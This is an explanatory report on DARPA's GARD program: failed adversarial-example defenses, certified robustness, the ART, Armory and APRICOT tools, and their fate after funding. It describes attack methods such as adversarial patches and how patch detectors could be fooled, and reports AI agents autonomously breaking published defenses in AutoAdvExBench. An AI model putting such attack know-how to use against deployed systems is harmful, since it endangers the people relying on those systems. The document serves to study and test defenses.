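The record since GARD mostly supports Draper's view that no defense lasts. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke ten methods of detecting attacks, then seven of nine defenses from one 2018 conference, then all 13 defenses in a later study. The seven conference defenses had made gradients hard for an attacker to follow without making the models much more robust, and attackers found other ways to fool them. Many researchers have worked on the problem. When Carlini and colleagues searched for defenses to use in a benchmark, they found 1,652 papers that might contain one.

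A more recent failure is diffusion purification, a defense that uses an image generator to clean an input before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues that defeated this defense. Earlier testers had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of the defense's random choices.

Adversarial training has held up better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the most robust model correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the comparison date from 2024.

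The problem is still unsolved by GARD's own scale. If an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, which is the assumption most favorable to the defense, the best CIFAR-10 model has a DFOM of 0.76 to 0.79, depending on which ordinary model supplies N. That would pass GARD's second phase but not its third. GARD was also aiming for datasets on the scale of ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand categories. On ImageNet, Bunzel's 30 models average 46.69% accuracy under attack, a DFOM of about 0.57 on the same assumption, even though the attacker may change each value by only 4.

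Draper said that robustness means giving up "a little bit of accuracy," which now looks optimistic for adversarial training. On unaltered images, the CIFAR-10 models in the same test are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and make about two and a half times as many mistakes. Segment and Complete avoided this loss, but it defends only against patches.

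DARPA's 2019 complaint that defenses work against only one kind of change is also still valid. Talluri cites a 2023 study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

Certified defenses come closest to the theory that Draper wanted. They prove that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one approach, which limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If L is that limit, and s₁ and s₂ are the highest and second-highest scores for an image, then no change with a Euclidean length below r can alter the label, where

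r = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

With L at 1 and a gap of 0.6 between the scores, r is about 0.42. For a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, that is like changing every value by about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The proof takes no more computation than classifying the image once, but it shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

Proving robustness also greatly reduces accuracy. The best certified result on CIFAR-10 in the comparison in *LipNeXt* (2026) is 49.0% at a radius of about 0.42, from a network that classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. Uncertified models on RobustBench average 76.36% at a slightly larger radius of 0.5, according to Bunzel, but a stronger attack may yet lower this figure. Draper's statement that practice is well ahead of theory still holds if practice means surviving the attacks people have tried.

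The radius r is the field's closest equivalent to a key length, though it measures how large a change an attacker needs, not how much work the attack takes. It also requires a definition of a small change, which is much harder to give for language models because an attacker can type anything. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness to small changes in images remains "largely unsolved" after a decade, and that the problem is harder to define, solve and measure for language models. They see little hope of principled defenses without formal definitions of what an attacker may do and what counts as a harmful answer.

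## The test tools and datasets GARD released, and what became of them

DARPA published GARD's tools in December 2021, about halfway through the program. Draper explained the decision by comparing the field with cryptography, which improved because cryptographers let outsiders attack their work. In the announcement, he said technology gets better when its makers are open to "letting people take a run at things" (DARPA, 2021). He also said people often trust a system because they know "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested it.

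GARD released a test platform called Armory, a library of attacks and defenses called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a set of photographs called APRICOT, and a Google course built around defenses that don't work.

The comparison with cryptography holds only in part. People can place some trust in a cipher that has survived years of public attack, but few defenses against adversarial examples have survived. People have therefore mostly learned from openness what not to rely on, which is still useful to know before buying a system.

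Another reason Draper gave the Open Source Initiative for open source was that countries buy software from one another, so safe American software isn't much use if the Canadian software connected to it is insecure. He wanted a large and varied community to judge whether a system was secure, rather than one or two experts. He also thought that open societies do well when individuals have power, and that open source supports this. He didn't discuss whether the tools might also help attackers. ART does contain attacks, although GARD's researchers worked from attacks that were already public.

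### ART and Armory

Draper described ART as a tool for developers, who can use it to attack their own models and add current defenses while they build. Armory is for test and evaluation (T&E) teams, who check a system before their organization relies on it and may not have built it. Universities wrote most of the algorithms that GARD added to ART. Companies did most of the work on testing, which Draper said academics tend not to do.

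ART is older than GARD. Talluri dates the paper describing it to 2018, a year before DARPA announced the program. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM started the project, later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm and still leads its development. Besides evasion and poisoning, ART covers extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and inference, in which an attacker learns private facts about the training data. GARD added datasets and evaluation methods and tried to make the library a standard.

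Armory is built on ART. All its attacks and defenses follow ART's format, so a tester can swap one for another without rewriting the rest. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the tester writes a configuration file and starts the test with one command. Armory then opens a container (an isolated environment with the necessary software installed), runs the evaluation, saves the results and removes the container. Another laboratory can repeat the test by running the same file.

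Armory's *Scenarios* includes a worked example using overhead images, with these steps:

1. The tester chooses a scenario, which sets out what the attacker wants and can do. Here, a program sorts overhead images into 45 kinds of scene, and a person watches it passively or not at all. The attacker wants to hide a scene or draw attention to a dull one.
2. The tester supplies a model or uses Armory's, an ordinary image network further trained on 500 images of each kind of scene.
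3. Armory measures accuracy on unaltered images, which is 93%.
4. Armory attacks the model. The attacker has to prepare one change in advance that works on every image, as a physical attacker would. A pattern that people wouldn't notice at a glance cuts accuracy to 6%. A patch covering up to a quarter of the image cuts it to 23%.
5. Armory adds a defense and measures again. With JPEG compression, accuracy is 92% on unaltered images, 40% against the pattern and 21% against the patch.

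On GARD's DFOM scale, JPEG compression scores 0.39 against the pattern and slightly below zero against the patch. The 0.39 overstates its robustness, because Armory prepared the attack against the undefended model. JPEG compression is also the baseline for GARD's other score, DIBD. Because it does worse than no defense against the patch, DIBD's denominator is negative there, and better defenses get lower scores.

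Compression also did harm in other scenarios. In a test on 100 recordings, an attack raised a speech recognition system's word error rate from 10% to 46%, and compressing the audio as MP3 raised it further to 53%.

GARD's last phase combined different kinds of sensor, and two of Armory's scenarios suggest that a second sensor doesn't always help against an attack. One model classified land using radar and optical satellite images. A patch covering 5% of the image from one of the two sensors cut its accuracy from 58.3% to zero, presumably because the model depended so heavily on each sensor that an attacker needed to corrupt only one. In simulated driving scenes, a small patch cut a detector's score from 0.43 to 0.19 when the detector used only an ordinary camera, but from 0.51 to just 0.48 when it also had depth data. The driving test used only ten images for each patch size.

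### APRICOT

MITRE created APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) so that researchers could study physical attacks without printing and photographing patches themselves. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (*APRICOT*, 2019) designed the patches to make an object detector report something that isn't there. They chose ten objects, including an apple, a cat, a person and a suitcase. For each object, they made a round patch and a square patch against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), for a total of 60 patches. They optimized each patch over many backgrounds, sizes and rotations, then printed it ten inches across on matte card.

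Twenty volunteers took the patches to public places in the summer of 2019 and photographed them with their phones. Each volunteer got three patches and had to photograph them in at least five locations, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. They took 1,011 photographs, each showing one patch that generally fills about 2% of the picture.

Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object there with a confidence above 0.30. The reported box had to overlap the patch and be no more than twice its size, so that a patch lying on a bench wouldn't get credit when the detector found the bench. Targeted success means the detector reported the object the attacker wanted, and untargeted success means it reported any object. For comparison, they also pasted each patch digitally into 15 ordinary photographs. These are the results for patches tested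 on the detector they were designed to fool:

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, physical | Untargeted, digital | Untargeted, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The pasted patches filled between 5% and 25% of the picture, so they were usually much larger than the photographed ones. This may be partly why, in these figures, laboratory results seem to greatly exaggerate the danger. Braunegg and colleagues also break the results down by size, which changes the conclusion for Faster R-CNN. Among patches filling less than a tenth of the picture, targeted success was 7% for pasted patches and 15% for photographed ones. In the 11 photographs where the patch was larger than that, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object every time.

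So the fall from 50% to 17% seems to be mainly due to the size of the patches rather than to printing and photographing them. Eleven photographs are too few to establish how well large patches work, but they are a reason not to dismiss the threat. An attacker needs a large patch or one close to the camera. Untargeted success also fell among small patches, from 80% to 41%, although the photographed patches were probably smaller even within that group.

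The untargeted figures are harder to interpret. The detectors often mistook round patches for kites and umbrellas, and square ones for televisions and books. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that the bright colors caused the kite detections. Without a comparison using harmless colorful posters, it's hard to tell how much of the 43% is due to the adversarial pattern.

The photographed patches also transferred poorly between detectors. Against detectors they weren't designed for, their targeted success ranged from zero to 14%, and their untargeted success from 15% to 39%. This makes patches an unlikely way to cause the citywide crashes in Draper's scenario.

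#### Finding the patches

Braunegg and colleagues also tested ways to defend against patches by detecting them. They trained a detector to recognize both patches and normal objects, using ordinary photographs with patches pasted in. On APRICOT's test photographs, it found 98.1% of the patches, with an average precision of 0.943.

Braunegg and colleagues then trained the same kind of detector on squares and circles of random noise, with no adversarial patterns. It found 97.9% of the patches with an average precision of 0.936. The detectors had apparently learned to notice brightly colored, busy shapes. This works against APRICOT's patches, but an attacker who made a patch look more natural could probably get past the detectors, as the researchers acknowledge.

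They also tried methods that need no examples of patches. One randomly switches off parts of a detector's network and measures how much its output varies. This separated false detections caused by patches from other detections fairly well. Another compresses and reconstructs small squares of the image, then flags those it reconstructs poorly. It found many patches but also flagged foliage. Braunegg and colleagues caution that these methods "should not be considered the answer," because even a small error rate can be catastrophic in practice.

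#### APRICOT and DAPRICOT

In its 2021 announcement, DARPA wrote that APRICOT "lets users project things in 3D." This appears to be a mistake, because the dataset consists of flat photographs, and MITRE's paper *APRICOT* gives the locations of patches and objects only as boxes drawn on the image.

DARPA probably meant a related dataset, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), which Armory's documentation describes. Its photographs show green screens in place of printed patches and come with information about the lighting, so a tester can insert a new patch and make it look physically present. This allows adaptive attacks, which APRICOT's fixed patches do not. In Armory's baseline tests, one attack made the detector report the chosen object 99% of the time and another 56%. JPEG compression didn't reduce either figure.

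### Google's broken defenses

The fourth part of the release is a self-study course from Google Research. It contains "test dummies," DARPA's term for simple versions of defenses that researchers already know how to break. Each represents a common idea, and students practice by working out why it fails.

The course addresses a persistent problem, which is that mistakes in testing can make a weak defense look strong. According to Carlini and colleagues, later researchers have shown that more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses don't work. The usual mistake is to run a standard attack, see it fail and conclude that the model is robust, when the defense has only hidden the gradients the attack relies on. DARPA describes another mistake, which is to assume that a defense works against a broad range of attacks when a minor variation defeats it. A T&E team with good software can still make either mistake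 and reach the wrong answer.

Carlini and colleagues later reused 24 of the course's defenses as the easy part of AutoAdvExBench, a test of whether AI agents can break defenses on their own. The hard part uses real research code. They found 211 suitable papers that linked to code, but most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. An agent counts as having broken a defense if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

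The results changed quickly within 2025. The July figures come from Carlini and colleagues' updated paper.

| Agent | Course defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March) | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 (July) | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents (July) | 87% | 37% |

The agents had trouble with messy old code as well as with the defenses themselves, so the gap between the columns doesn't mean that the real defenses were much more robust. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35, or 31%.

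All these models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Work on language models suggests that agents have improved. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that in 2026 an AI agent devised attacks that did much better than existing methods.

Automation could also help defenders. In the March tests, each attempt to break a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. If agents become reliable, a developer could use one to attack every new defense before release, and Draper's "skilled evaluator" might not have to be a person. But if an agent failed to break a defense, that would not prove the defense works, just as a failed standard attack doesn't.

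### After DARPA's funding

Draper told the Open Source Initiative that DARPA's role was to start something that could sustain itself and then get out. He hoped that by 2024 an international open-source community would carry on the work, with IBM organizing it around ART and Two Six Technologies around Armory.

In May 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing posted a summary of GARD that listed all four tools and linked to their shared website, gardproject.org. By March 2024, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI, had received some of the tools. DARPA's Matt Turek said the military could customize them for its own needs. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

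At the Chief Digital and AI Office, the work continues in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that supplies software for testing AI. One of its tools is IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, which in effect adapts ART, Draper's tool for developers, to serve his other audience, testers. ART is meant to cover every kind of model and threat, whereas HEART offers a selection of ART's methods for test and evaluation engineers working on military systems. According to HEART's documentation, it follows a shared format that lets it work with other JATIC tools, records information about each test so that others can check it, and has an interface for people who write little code.

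HEART also has instructional material on defenses. *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the "gold standard," and its section on certified defenses is still marked "TODO."

Armory also received Pentagon funding. Two Six rebuilt it as Armory-library, partly under a US Army contract for JATIC, and archived the original in 2024. The new version is easier to add to other software and doesn't need containers. But it specializes in evasion attacks and leaves poisoning for a future release, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. The original Armory had a poisoning scenario based on German traffic signs.

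The projects differ enormously in popularity. These figures come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a download counter, Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a project directory, and Ecosyste.ms:

| Project | Downloads in a month | Stars on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 27,716 | 5,717 |
| Original Armory | 227 | 183 |
| Armory-library | 61 | 18 |

The counts were taken at different times, include automated downloads, and may miss military users who get the software another way. But ART's lead is too large for these problems to explain. The original Armory also had more downloads than its replacement, even though it had received no new code for at least a year.

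Ecosyste.ms counted 73 changes to Armory-library's code in a year, by only three contributors. It also lists the library as requiring version 1.15.1 of ART, several releases behind the current one. Draper had hoped that users could download new defenses as soon as someone added them to ART, but with that requirement, Armory-library users would have to wait for Two Six to update the requirement first.

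Development of ART has slowed. Version 1.20.0 added support for newer models in YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and dropped support for the first version of TensorFlow, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Version 1.20.1 followed on July 7, 2025, and was still the latest in June 2026, though developers were working on the code as late as December 2025. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* records a security flaw in ART that affects versions through 1.20.1.

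Draper was right that IBM and Two Six would carry on, but his hope for a self-sustaining community has only partly come true. ART has a large public following, though it started before GARD and IBM still leads it. Armory has survived mainly on funding from another part of the Pentagon, not on support from the independent international community he described. On its program page, DARPA still lists the four tools and invites researchers to check back for updates, but it doesn't mention gardproject.org, where Draper had told everyone to start.
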